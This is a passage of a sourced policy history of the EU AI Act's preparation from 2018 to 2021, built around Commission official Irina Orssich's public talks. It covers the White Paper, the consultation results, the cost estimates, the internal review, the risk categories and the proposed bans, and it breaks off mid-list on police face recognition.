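# Irina Orssich on the making of the EU's 2020 AI White Paper and 2021 AI Act proposal

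## Who Irina Orssich is and how the Commission prepares a law

Irina Orssich is a German lawyer and an official of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. She works on artificial intelligence policy in DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, which prepared the draft of the EU's AI Act. The Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets rules for developing, selling and using AI in the Union. The Commission began in 2018 with funding plans and voluntary ethical principles, then published a discussion document (the White Paper) in February 2020 and proposed binding rules in April 2021. Between 2019 and 2021 Orssich was one of the officials who explained these steps in public, mostly at events organised by think tanks.

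Orssich studied law in Freiburg and European law in Saarbrücken, and in Berlin she passed the second state examination, which qualifies German lawyers to practise, according to *Irina Orssich*, a speaker biography from Knowledge4Innovation. Before working on AI, she was a legal adviser on competition and state aid law (the rules that limit government subsidies to companies) and worked on audiovisual, digital and regional development policy, according to *Irina Orssich*, a profile by the think tank ITIF.

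In April 2019 Orssich was a policy officer coordinating AI strategies. By June 2021 she was AI team leader in a unit for digitising industry, the title Philippe Lorenz used to introduce her in *Background Discussion* (2021), an online interview with the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. She later became head of sector for AI policy. A sector is a subdivision of a unit, so a head of unit, a director and a director-general all rank above her. The latest dated listing with that title is a page from IRDT, a digital-law institute in Trier, for a book it published in 2025. OECD's undated profile, *Irina Orssich*, gives the same title. The official directory of the European Union (2025), dated 16 November, does not list her, but it covers the Commission's AI Office only down to heads of unit, so it does not show whether she still holds the post.

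### How a Commission proposal comes about

Gabriele Mazzini, a DG CONNECT official who worked on the AI Act from its beginnings, explained the division of labour to a Geneva audience in Diplo's *Unpacking the EU AI Act* (2024). An EU law of this kind has to start with a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the national governments, must then agree on a single text, rather like the two chambers of a national legislature.

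Most of what Orssich explained in public concerns the steps before that point. The responsible department gathers advice, often from an outside expert group. It may then publish a White Paper, which sets out options without committing the Commission, and invite comments from anyone. Officials write an impact assessment, a study that compares the options, normally including doing nothing, and estimates their costs. An internal review board examines the study and can send it back for more work. Policy officers and lawyers draft the articles, other departments comment on the draft, and finally the commissioners, the political heads of the institution, adopt it together. From then on the text belongs to the Commission as a whole, which is one reason it is hard to tell from outside who wrote which parts.

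| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 April 2018 | The Commission publishes *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, its first AI strategy |
| June 2018 | The High-Level Expert Group starts work; regular meetings with member states on AI begin |
| 7 December 2018 | Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence |
| 18 December 2018 | The expert group publishes draft ethics guidelines for comment |
| 8 April 2019 | Final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI |
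| 19 February 2020 | White Paper; a public consultation opens and runs until June |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission adopts the proposal for an AI Act, with an impact assessment and a revised Coordinated Plan |

The proposal in the last row was still far from becoming law. Parliament and Council each amend a proposal, and their negotiators then meet with the Commission in sessions known as trilogues. Orssich warned her Berlin audience, two months after the Commission adopted the proposal, that the result might be "something very different from what we were proposing". It was very different in one respect, because Parliament and Council added rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots. The Commission's draft had no provision for these models, as Mazzini told the Geneva audience. Orssich's 2021 explanations therefore describe the draft, and they apply to the Act only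 where the draft survived.

### The expert group and its seven requirements

In this case, the outside advice came from the High-Level Expert Group. The Commission appointed its 52 members from companies, universities and civil society, and Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired it. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who was not a member, describes an encounter with him in her chapter of the conference volume *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, 2025). At a conference in December 2018, she came upon a member of the group berating Ala-Pietilä. The member complained that the group had too many people from industry and that its academics and campaigners knew too little about building AI. Bryson had heard the same complaint from others. Ala-Pietilä asked her for a two-page list of points, which she wrote and also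 posted on her blog. Bryson reports that much of it influenced the group's final document.

That is one person's flattering recollection, but the route into the process was evidently quite informal. Anyone could also take the formal route of commenting on the draft guidelines, and Bryson did that too.

The guidelines bind nobody. The group held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, left the first of these to existing law, and drew up seven requirements for the other two:

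1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices about a system, and someone can step in.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system resists attack, gives accurate and reliable results, and has a fallback if it fails.
3. Privacy and data governance: personal data is protected, and the data behind the system is of good quality.
4. Transparency: others can trace and explain how the system reached a result, and users know that they are dealing with an AI.
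5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the developers avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible.
6. Societal and environmental wellbeing: the developers consider effects on society, democracy and the environment.
7. Accountability: outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can get redress.

Mazzini said that the drafters borrowed "some of the requirements" above, but did not list which. He did name the Act's main demands on high-risk systems, which must meet set requirements before sale because they could harm safety or fundamental rights: data governance, transparency, human oversight, robustness and accuracy. Each can clearly be traced to the first four items above. Fairness entered the law indirectly, since Orssich said in Berlin that the demand for good training data was a way to avoid bias and discrimination. Societal and environmental wellbeing has no counterpart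 in either official's list. This is perhaps unsurprising, because it is hard to see how anyone would test recruitment software for its effect on democracy before it goes on sale.

### The work with member states

Orssich did coordinate a second line of work, which ran alongside the work on ethics. From June 2018 the Commission met regularly with representatives of national governments in an expert group on AI and the digitisation of industry. The first result was the Coordinated Plan of December 2018, which encouraged every member state to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019 and to work with the Commission on common ways to measure how widely AI was used.

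In Berlin, Lorenz asked Orssich whether the Commission's package was a reaction to the many national strategies. She replied that some of them existed because the Commission had asked for them. Most member states had no strategy when the plan came out; by June 2021 most had adopted one and the others were finishing theirs. Orssich said the purpose of coordinating was to let a country strong in some field of research serve as a base for the whole Union, so that nobody had to duplicate work.

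Her earliest recorded remarks on the subject date from 4 April 2019, four days before the expert group's guidelines came out. She spoke in Brussels alongside a Lithuanian minister and diplomats from Finland, France and the Netherlands, at an event held by the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to the American think tank ITIF. According to Chivot's summary of the discussion, *Event Recap*, Orssich wanted each country to decide where to invest based on its own strengths and weaknesses. She and the French speaker thought that Europe had good research institutes and plenty of data, but struggled to attract talent and keep what its start-ups developed.

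The Commission had set aside €1.5 billion for AI research over two years, a yearly increase of 70 per cent, and hoped that public and private spending across the Union would reach €20 billion a year over the following decade. It was also setting up a monitoring programme, AI Watch, to develop indicators with the member states and track the investment.

Orssich also argued that regulators had to work out an ethical policy for AI together with member states and businesses. According to Chivot, the Commission reasoned that AI would succeed only if people wanted to use it, and that they would want to use it only if they trusted it. The Finnish and Dutch representatives already wanted any regulation to avoid being prescriptive. Chivot does not record Orssich mentioning a coming law on AI. The summary is short, so the omission may mean little, but her remarks do fit an official whose job was then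 investment and coordination, with ethics as a support for both.

She still held that view after the proposal came out, telling Lorenz that trust and excellence were "two sides of the same coin". The package of 21 April 2021 also included a revised Coordinated Plan, with new chapters on climate, health, agriculture and international cooperation, but the press wrote almost entirely about the regulation. Asked why, she suggested that "everybody likes to complain about these people in Brussels regulating again", and added, more seriously, that a regulation lasts longer than a spending plan.

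### Her part in the AI Act

Three people have briefly described her role in the law itself. Lorenz called her "extensively involved" in the draft when he introduced her in 2021. In the introduction to the volume that Raue and colleagues edited, Antje von Ungern-Sternberg writes that Orssich was involved in the legislative process and is now responsible for the Commission's implementation of the Act. In the same book, Bryson counts her among the "heroes in the room" for the last 37 hours of the trilogue, the negotiation that ended in a political deal in December 2023.

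These introductions are courtesies from hosts and fellow speakers, and Bryson says that she herself was not in that room. I see no reason to doubt their basic point that Orssich worked on the file from the preparation of the draft to the final bargaining, but they don't show what she contributed. Neither the introductions nor her biographies attribute any passage of the White Paper or the proposal to her. The biographies don't mention drafting. TU Wien's *Irina Orssich*, for instance, lists "ethical and regulatory aspects" of AI among her responsibilities.

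By contrast, while Mazzini was still at DG CONNECT as team leader for the AI Act, European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini* credited him with having co-authored the White Paper and "designed and co-drafted" the proposal. OECD's *Gabriele Mazzini*, which gives his affiliation as MIT, says he "designed and led the drafting". Speakers usually supply such profiles themselves, and the OECD one gives him a larger role. But IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, also calls him the Act's "chief architect and lead author", and no comparable description of anyone else has been found.

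He did not write the proposal alone. European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* of Yordanka Ivanova, a legal and policy officer, names her as one of the team that drafted it. The drafters worked under Lucilla Sioli, the director responsible for developing AI policy, and Kilian Gross, who was in charge of developing and coordinating that policy at DG CONNECT. Both moved to the new AI Office in 2024, as Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported. Since then Sioli has run the Office and Gross has run its regulatory unit, so von Ungern-Sternberg's phrase about implementation overstates Orssich's role if it is read to mean that Orssich is in charge of implementation.

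I would guess from their job titles that Mazzini led on the legal text while Orssich led on the wider policy, including work with the member states. No source states this division outright.

### How far the sources can be trusted

Six sources record her public explanations: summaries of three ITIF events (April 2019, March 2020 and July 2020), the Berlin transcript, a slide deck and a short chapter in the Trier volume.

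The summaries paraphrase Orssich. Chivot both moderated the 2019 discussion and wrote it up, and ITIF is generally sceptical of regulation. Such summaries are decent evidence for the topics Orssich raised but weak evidence for her exact wording or emphasis. Slides preserve the wording of the headings but not the argument that went with them.

The Berlin transcript is the fullest record, and the only one that lets a reader follow her reasoning from question to answer, but it contains transcription errors. One harmless error has her ask the audience to imagine the regulation "as a permit", when she goes on to describe a broad bottom layer with narrower ones above, which is plainly a pyramid. Other errors change the meaning. The transcript has her say that the Commission did not want "to regulate the high technology", but she almost certainly said "whole", since she had just explained that it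 would not regulate an entire technology. A pending American bill on facial recognition becomes an "illegal act", presumably "a legal act". Where a point depends on a single word, the official text of the proposal is the safer source.

The 2025 chapter is the only one of the six that she wrote as continuous prose for publication, and it is the least useful for the history. Although it appears under the heading "Making of the AI Act", its text of about three pages mostly summarises the finished law. It correctly calls the list of regulated products Annex I, but later calls it Annex II, its number in the 2021 draft. According to a footnote, the views are hers and not the Commission's. The talk on which the chapter is based, given at a conference in Trier in September 2024, seems to have been more detailed, since IRDT describes it as a detailed overview of how the Act developed.

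Her position in Berlin was nearly the reverse of the one in that footnote. She spoke as a Commission official about a Commission proposal and said "we" throughout. Her account therefore gives the institution's reasoning. She knew the file well but had a duty to defend it, so she would not have mentioned on Zoom any argument she had lost inside DG CONNECT.

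## From voluntary guidelines to a draft law, 2020 to 2021

Lorenz opened his June 2021 interview by asking Orssich why the EU had to govern AI at all. According to the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung transcript, she began with the Commission's reasoning in 2019 that people would use AI only if they trusted it. Many did not trust it, fearing that AI would take over the world, as in science fiction, and worrying about what would happen to their data and whether the systems would discriminate. Creating trust was therefore "a part of the promotion" of AI, and the Commission concluded that it needed a law where a use of AI carried a real risk. This is what she meant by calling trust and excellence two sides of the same coin. Fourteen member states had used the same image in the title of a joint position paper on AI in 2020.

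### From low trust to binding law

She argues that people who distrust AI use it less, and that binding rules make them trust it more. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already named lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI, but cited no evidence. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with the proposal, cited a survey of European companies in which 65 per cent called citizens' lack of trust an obstacle to adopting AI, though only about a quarter called it a major one.

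The same document gives better evidence from facial recognition, where distrust clearly lost the industry business. In March 2020 a market forecaster predicted that sales would grow by 14.5 per cent a year until 2027. Three months later, after claims that the systems discriminated, IBM stopped developing and selling them, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police.

There is much less evidence for the second step. Officials wrote that users trust legal requirements, which they can enforce in court, more than voluntary commitments, but offered no survey or case in support. One poll they cited is, if anything, evidence against the claim. About 56 per cent of consumers in nine member states had little trust in the authorities' ability to control AI, so a law that those authorities enforce may not reassure them much. Companies also had mixed views. In a German survey of 500 firms,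 87 per cent favoured regulation based on risk, while 54 per cent thought that regulating AI inhibits innovation, a figure that appears only in a footnote.

The draft's new requirements also addressed some of the fears Orssich named more directly than others. They addressed discrimination most directly. The GDPR already protected personal data, and requiring providers to keep technical documentation would do little to reassure people whose fear of AI came from films.

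Critics thought the law would hinder AI. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) predicted that it would limit the development and use of AI in Europe and impose significant costs on businesses and consumers. Commission officials had partly conceded the point in their own assessment. They wrote that the effect on innovation depended on "two contradicting factors", but did not show which would be stronger: compliance costs make AI projects less attractive, while greater trust raises demand.

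The trust argument alone therefore cannot justify the law. The officials also argued from rights, using the example of recruitment software that would make a profit only if its provider did nothing to stop it discriminating against women. They accepted that the law might drive such a product off the market, because the right to equal treatment came first. This reasoning holds even if the rules reduce the use of AI. Orssich also gave it later in the same interview, when she said that the Commission had chosen to regulate uses that put safety or fundamental rights at risk. For most products, her two reasons support the same rules. They lead to different conclusions when a rule protects people but makes a product unprofitable, and in those cases the Commission based its choice on rights.

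Neither reason explains why the Commission acted when it did. The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), the German text of the proposal, traces the draft to a political promise by Ursula von der Leyen, who announced in her guidelines for the 2019–2024 Commission that it would propose legislation on the human and ethical aspects of AI. The promise committed the Commission to legislating before it asked the public whether it should. Parliament added pressure in October 2020 by adopting a resolution that contained the full text of a regulation. Orssich did not mention von der Leyen's promise when she explained the law to Lorenz.

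### The White Paper's test for high risk

In the White Paper, the European Commission proposed new duties only for high-risk AI. AI would count as high-risk if it met two conditions. First, it had to operate in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector. The law would list these sectors exhaustively. Second, the particular use had to be risky. A hospital's appointment-booking system would meet only the first condition, since a fault in it would not normally endanger anyone. The Commission suggested judging a use by whether it changed people's legal position, could injure them or cause serious damage, or had consequences they could not reasonably avoid.

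The Commission then named uses that would count as high-risk in any sector, including recruitment and other uses affecting workers' rights, as well as remote biometric identification and similarly intrusive surveillance. These exceptions show a weakness in the test, because a supermarket and a steelworks can both use software to rank job applicants, and no list of sectors would reliably cover that use. In the 2021 proposal, the Commission still identified risky fields but listed the individual uses within them.

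High-risk AI would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with further rules for remote biometric identification. Oversight could take different forms. For example, the rules might allow only a human to reject a social security claim but let a system reject a credit card application as long as a person could review the decision afterwards. The Commission also wanted compliance to be checked before a system was sold.

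For all other AI, the White Paper included the option of a voluntary label. A company could follow the requirements, or a similar set written for the label, and receive a quality mark that customers would recognise. A company that joined would be bound by the rules.

These legal requirements came from the expert group's seven ethical ones. The European Commission's impact assessment gives the reasons for the selection, which Mazzini did not discuss. Four carried over directly, fairness was kept in the rules on data, and accountability became a duty to keep documentation. Officials left privacy out because the GDPR and its counterpart for the police already covered it. They dropped environmental and social wellbeing as too vague for a legal act and too hard to apply.

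The trial of the guidelines also influenced the choice. In the second half of 2019, more than 350 organisations tested the expert group's assessment list, a set of questions for companies. They reported that existing law already contained some of the seven requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

### The plan in March 2020

Orssich presented the next steps in an ITIF webinar on 25 March 2020, five weeks after the White Paper came out and early in the first COVID-19 lockdowns. The other speakers were a Lithuanian vice-minister, a Google policy manager and Magdalena Piech, who worked for the online marketplace Allegro and chaired a European technology lobby. According to Chivot's *European AI Priorities Over The Next 6 Months*, Orssich said the consultation would run until 31 May, a large public event would follow in mid-September,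 and the Commission would still present its proposals in December.

| Step | Orssich's date in March 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation closes | 31 May 2020 | 14 June 2020 |
| Public event | Mid-September 2020 | By July, she expected an online event in early October |
| Proposal | December 2020 | 21 April 2021 |

The consultation deadline had already been extended once from the 19 May date given in the White Paper. Orssich did not foresee another extension but said that the course of the pandemic could change this. Her caution was justified, and a two-week delay was modest in the circumstances. The Commission's internal review explains the rest of the proposal's four-month delay.

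Piech argued at the webinar that low-risk AI needed no further regulation and that self-regulation might do instead. Orssich would not commit herself on the voluntary label. She said the Commission was waiting for the consultation, the expert group and the organisations testing the assessment list. She had a reason to wait, since the expert group was still revising the list and was due to finish in June.

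### What the consultation could show

By July 2020 Orssich had preliminary results, which she shared with another ITIF panel. In *Is the EU’s AI Policy Headed in the Right Direction?*, Chivot reports 1,215 responses. Only 3 per cent of respondents thought that current EU legislation dealt sufficiently with concerns about AI, and 33 per cent favoured changing it. On a different question, 43 per cent wanted compulsory requirements only for high-risk AI. Eighty-five per cent favoured some assessment before sale, and most wanted regulation to cover biometric tools.

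The 33 per cent figure evidently covers only respondents who said current law has gaps. The European Commission's later impact assessment divided the answers on existing law into at least three groups: current law is sufficient, current law has gaps, or new legislation is needed. Chivot's summary omits the share who wanted new legislation, the answer most relevant to the Commission's plans. That share was 40 per cent among small and medium-sized firms and 48 per cent among academic and research institutions.

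The 3 per cent figure is harder to reconcile with the later breakdown, in which 16 per cent of small and medium-sized firms found current law sufficient. These firms were about twice as common among respondents who gave that answer as among all respondents. If both statements are right, about 8 per cent of all respondents should have found current law sufficient. The two sets of figures may count non-answers differently. Satisfaction with existing law was low on either figure, but 3 per cent looks too precise to rely on.

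The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) records that industry and public authorities agreed with limiting compulsory rules to high-risk AI, while citizens and civil society groups were more likely to disagree. Only 43 per cent of respondents endorsed this limit, on which the whole draft depends, though the rest must include people with no opinion. The 85 per cent who supported "ex-ante assessment" may well disagree about who should carry it out, because the term covers both a company checking its own system and an outside body doing so.

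The biometric result is more reliable. About 28 per cent of respondents wanted a general ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, and 29 per cent wanted specific EU rules or guidelines before anyone used it there. About another 20 per cent would have allowed it only under certain conditions or with extra requirements. Only 6 per cent saw no need for further rules.

Anyone could respond to the consultation, so respondents were people and organisations that already cared about AI policy. Academic and research institutions made up 14 per cent of the sample. The mix of respondents could greatly change a headline result. For example, 55 per cent of the citizens who answered wanted the biometric ban, twice the overall share. Officials can learn from such a consultation which objections to expect and from whom, but a result such as "85 per cent favour assessment before sale" describes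 only the people who answered, not Europeans in general.

The July panel raised one of these objections in person. Renaud Vedel, who coordinated France's AI strategy, pointed out that the GDPR predated the current wave of AI, and panellists warned that strict limits on the use of personal data were holding European developers back. They wanted any AI law to come gradually and fit with the GDPR. Orssich replied that the Commission was looking for gaps in the large body of law that already applied to AI, and that it knew the framework had to be clear and promote innovation. This answered the worry about duplication, but Chivot records no answer from her to the complaint that the existing rules were themselves too strict.

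### The options and their cost

The impact assessment compares five options with a baseline of no new AI law:

- a voluntary label (option 1);
- separate rules for particular sectors or uses (option 2);
- one law with compulsory requirements for high-risk AI (option 3);
- the same law plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI (option 3+);
- compulsory requirements for all AI (option 4).

The European Commission chose option 3+. Officials doubted that enough companies would apply for a label, and thought that separate laws would take too long and might define AI inconsistently. Rules for all AI systems would cost far more and add little trust in the many harmless ones. The Commission thus rejected the label, which Orssich had left open in March 2020, both as an alternative to binding law and as an addition to it. It chose codes of conduct as the addition instead, even though the Council,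 Parliament and the fourteen governments mentioned above had all asked for a label.

To estimate the cost, officials assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop and added up the working time each requirement would take.

| Requirement | Cost per system | In the headline figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
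| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No: competent firms do this anyway |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No: the user bears this, not the supplier |

The three costs that officials counted total just under €11,000. They then cut this by about a third, because firms would do part of the work without a law, and arrived at €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or "roughly 4-5%" of the development cost. All five rows total €29,277, or 17 per cent. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, a report on the supporting study by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, gives the same percentage. The two percentages that circulated in 2021 thus seem to come from the same numbers, and the gap between them depends on which costs are attributed to the law.

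The estimate for the whole economy was €100 million to €500 million by 2025, plus around €100 million for verification. It depended heavily on the assumption that only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk. Officials reasoned that high-risk systems were the exception, but the percentage was little more than an informed guess because the legislators had not yet settled the list.

ITIF's Center for Data Innovation claimed that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. CEPS (2021) replied that this misreported its study, which had put the cost of a new quality management system (a company's documented procedures for controlling its own work) at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. Only a firm with no such system would pay the full amount. The correction is fair, but the estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 still leaves out this large cost, which a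 start-up selling its first recruitment tool might have to pay.

### The internal review and the delay

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer, was also unhappy about costs. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both of the board's verdicts. DG CONNECT submitted its draft assessment on 18 November 2020, and the board met on 16 December and gave a negative opinion. It found that the draft did not explain what the options contained or why officials had rejected others. It asked officials to justify the four proposed bans and the list of high-risk systems, and to explain how a list that could change was compatible with legal certainty. It also found it unclear whether fixed costs would shut small firms out of the market, and asked for better use of the consultation, including minority views.

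DG CONNECT resubmitted the report on 23 February 2021 and this time received a positive opinion. The board still complained that the report did not justify its cost figures clearly or give their sources, and it asked why they differed from those in the supporting study. The published opinion is dated 22 March, a month before the Commission adopted the proposal.

These dates account for much of the delay. The December target could already not be met when the board met, because other departments still had to comment on the draft after the board approved it. The negative opinion then added about three months. The delay improved the published assessment, which has a table of rejected alternatives and a franker discussion of small firms. Officials admit there that support measures would not fully offset the costs and that some small firms might stay out of certain high-risk markets.

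Orssich does not appear to have commented in public on the five options, the cost estimates or the board's opinions. She came closest in the June 2021 interview, when Lorenz suggested that the law could overwhelm small companies. She said that the Commission had tried to write "very slim rules" and did not want a law that only companies with an army of lawyers could follow. But she said it could not exempt small firms, because their products carried the same risk. The assessment contains the same argument and explains that a small software company can reach millions of people.

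## Choosing what to regulate: uses of AI sorted by risk

In June 2021, Lorenz asked Orssich why the Commission had singled out high-risk applications. "We decided not to regulate an entire technology," she said, according to the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung transcript. The Commission would instead regulate particular uses of AI that put safety or fundamental rights at risk. She added that consumer, data protection and anti-discrimination law already applied to AI, so the Commission wanted to act only on risks specific to AI, and in a way that helped put those existing laws into practice.

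For example, an employer who rejects applicants because they are women breaks the law whether or not software is involved. But if software ranks the applicants, a rejected woman and a court may both be unable to find out why she came last unless the developer has checked the data and kept records. The proposal would require the developer to do both, which would make the existing right to equal treatment easier to enforce without creating a new one.

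In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission set a slightly lower threshold for acting than Orssich did. It wanted to intervene where there was good reason for concern, or where it could reasonably expect such a reason to arise in the near future.

### Why uses and not the technology or the sector

The European Commission based an AI system's classification on its intended purpose, as in product safety law, which means what a customer is supposed to use it for and how. Face-matching software, for example, can unlock a phone or pick a suspect out of a crowd, and rules for the whole technology would burden both uses equally. Rules for whole sectors would separate the police from the phone maker, but they would also cover the software police use to plan their holidays.

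The proposed law still depended partly on the technology, because its duties applied only to software built with techniques on a separate list, which the Commission could update. A recruiter who scored applicants with a paper checklist would have no new duties, even if the checklist was biased.

### The four categories

Orssich (2021) showed slides that sort AI into four categories in an online lecture for TU Wien on 8 June. The examples below come from those slides and from the Berlin interview nine days later.

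| Category | Her examples | Consequence under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal or no risk | Recommending books, music, films or clothes | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct |
| "Transparency" risk | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes | People must be able to know what they are dealing with |
| High risk | Recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring, medical devices | Set requirements and a conformity assessment before sale |
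| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | Ban |

Lorenz suggested the example of clothes, and Orssich agreed. She put recommendations in the lowest category because people can choose whether to use such a system. That is a sensible reason for not regulating a bookshop's recommendations, but a weaker one for a large social network, where software decides what millions of people see. The Commission had, however, proposed rules for those companies in a separate draft law, the Digital Services Act.

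According to a note on the slide, the categories are "not mutually exclusive". A chatbot that interviewed job applicants, for example, would be high-risk and would also have to disclose that it was a machine. Disclosure is therefore an extra duty that can apply at more than one risk level. In its memorandum, the European Commission counted only three categories: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal.

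A member of the Berlin audience objected that the draft covered only the tip of the pyramid and asked why there was no general transparency principle for everything below it. Orssich replied that the Commission had not found enough risk to justify one, that data protection law already set rules on what to tell people, and that the Commission wanted to balance innovation with obligations on companies. She invited feedback from anyone who thought more fields needed transparency.

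Her answer is only partly convincing. Data protection law requires companies to tell people how they use personal data, but its special rules on automated decisions mostly cover decisions made without a human. They help less when an employee decides on a computer's advice. The 2021 list of high-risk uses also had gaps. It left out the use of AI to price life insurance, though Parliament and the Council added life and health insurance in the 2024 Act.

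Even for high-risk systems, the proposal required little transparency towards the people affected. Orssich compared the required information to the leaflet in a box of pills, but that leaflet is read by the patient, whereas the "user" in the proposal is the organisation operating the system. For recruitment software, the instructions would go to the employer and not to the job applicant. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, criticise the proposal for giving no rights to people subjected to AI. Yeung was a member of the High-Level Expert Group, and Smuha coordinated it until July 2019.

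### Two routes into high risk

A system could be high-risk because of the product it belonged to. If it was a safety component of a product that an outside body already had to assess, such as a medical device or certain machinery, the new requirements would become part of that assessment. Orssich used a car to explain this in Berlin, which is slightly misleading because, according to the memorandum, the proposal would not apply directly to vehicles and aircraft. The European Commission would take the requirements into account when it later wrote rules under the separate laws for those products.

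The other route was for stand-alone systems, which are not part of a regulated product. Here the Commission named eight areas and listed individual uses within each:

- biometric identification and categorisation of people;
- critical infrastructure, such as water, gas and electricity;
- education and vocational training, including admissions and exam scoring;
- employment, including recruitment and the management of staff;
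- essential services, such as credit and social benefits;
- law enforcement, including profiling and lie detectors;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

Use in one of these areas did not by itself make a system high-risk. Software that graded pupils would be high-risk at every level of education, as Orssich confirmed to a questioner, but software that drew up the school timetable would not. In the volume edited by Raue and colleagues, von Ungern-Sternberg explains that people in all these areas either face someone powerful, such as an employer or the police, or need something, such as a school or a court, to exercise their rights. This explanation fits infrastructure less well, since the main worry there is physical safety.

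The proposal's list of high-risk uses replaced the White Paper's test, under which both the sector and the use had to be risky. Companies could look up whether a use was high-risk instead of judging it themselves. But a harmful use missing from the list would escape the requirements, and a harmless one that matched an entry would have to meet them. Parliament and Council later reduced the second problem by letting providers assess whether a listed system was truly high-risk. Smuha and Yeung think this further weakens already limited protection, because the companies making the assessment profit from a lenient answer.

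Another questioner in Berlin complained that all health care seemed to count as high-risk, even where the risk was much lower. Orssich said the Commission was always open to feedback, mentioned a consultation that would run until early August, and agreed that the Commission could remove something if that was reasonable.

She conceded more than she had to, since health care is not among the eight areas. Medical software would normally become high-risk through the product route, and only if the law on medical devices required an outside assessment, so a hospital's booking system would not be high-risk. The questioner still had a point, because that law requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, including fairly modest tools. The Commission had in effect used the medical device law to define which medical products were risky, so any correction would have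 to start with that law.

### A list that the Commission could extend

Annex III listed the eight areas and their uses. Orssich explained that AI was "a very dynamic technology" and that there might be risky uses "we just don't think of today". Amending an EU law normally can easily take years, but the Commission would be able to change the annex itself, and Parliament and Council could only object.

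Article 7 of the proposal limited this power to new uses that fell within one of the eight areas and posed at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. The Commission would consider, among other things, how much harm the use had already caused, how many people it could affect, whether they could avoid or reverse the outcome, and how well existing law protected them.

The Commission could thus add a new way of monitoring employees to the list fairly quickly, but it could not add a ninth area. The proposal also gave it no power to remove a use that turned out to be harmless, which could not have reassured the questioner who thought the list was already too long.

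### Three bans and their wording

The White Paper contained no bans. Smuha and Yeung point out that the expert group had recommended a precautionary approach to "unacceptable" risks in June 2019, and that the Commission ignored this in the White Paper. More than 60 non-governmental organisations then asked for prohibitions in an open letter. The proposal included four, in Article 5. Orssich illustrated each with a vivid example on her slides, though not all of them fit the article's wording.

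In one example, someone uses AI to find the most effective frequency for an inaudible sound that makes truck drivers drive longer than is healthy, then plays it in their cabins. Article 5 would ban an AI system that "deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to materially distort behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The drivers cannot hear the sound, it is meant to change their behaviour, and exhausted drivers have accidents. But if the employer used AI once to find the frequency and then played the sound through an ordinary loudspeaker, a lawyer could argue that no AI system "deploys" the technique.

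A scheduling app that pushed the same drivers with bonuses and constant alerts would certainly fall outside the ban, because they would notice the pressure. It is also a much more likely way to exhaust them. *AIA in-depth #2*, an analysis by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, concludes that the ban on manipulation covers only "a very rare and narrow set of practices". The European Commission argued in its memorandum that data protection, consumer and digital services law could deal with other manipulation of adults.

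Another slide describes a doll with a voice assistant that encourages a child to do progressively more dangerous things, disguised as a game. Article 5 would ban systems that exploit a group's vulnerability due to age or disability, again "in order to" distort behaviour in a way likely to cause harm. A manufacturer who wanted this to happen would clearly break the rule, but a manufacturer is far more likely to want a doll that children keep playing with, and to discover too late that it suggests dangerous games. That manufacturer would not have intended to distort the child's behaviour. Parliament and Council closed most of this gap in the 2024 Act by also covering systems that distort behaviour without that aim, though they required the harm to be significant.

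Orssich's example of social scoring is an AI system that identifies children in need of care from trivial facts about their parents, such as a missed doctor's appointment or a divorce. Article 5 applied only if the scoring was done by or for a public authority, rated people's trustworthiness over a period of time, and led to unfavourable treatment that was disproportionate or in an unrelated context. A visit from social workers because of one missed appointment would probably be disproportionate. It is less clear that the system rates trustworthiness, since its purpose is to find children at risk. That specific purpose also fits poorly with the slide's heading, "general purpose social scoring". The example is convincing mainly because Orssich describes the facts as insignificant, which an authority using them would be unlikely to do.

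Private companies could still have scored people this way. In November 2021 the Council of the EU extended the ban to them in a compromise text, and the 2024 Act also covers them. The Act contains eight bans, and *Chapter II*, a page from an unofficial guide to the Act, now lists ten. Uses could also move between categories. Orssich's slides listed emotion recognition as requiring disclosure, but the Act bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

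### Live face recognition by the police

Her fourth example is a system that compares every face on live video with a database to identify a terrorist. It appears among the prohibited practices, but it is close to a typical example of what the police would still be allowed to do.

The proposed ban covered "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. The police could nevertheless use it where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

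- to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect in a serious crime, meaning one on the list for the European Arrest Warrant that carries a maximum sentence of at least three years.

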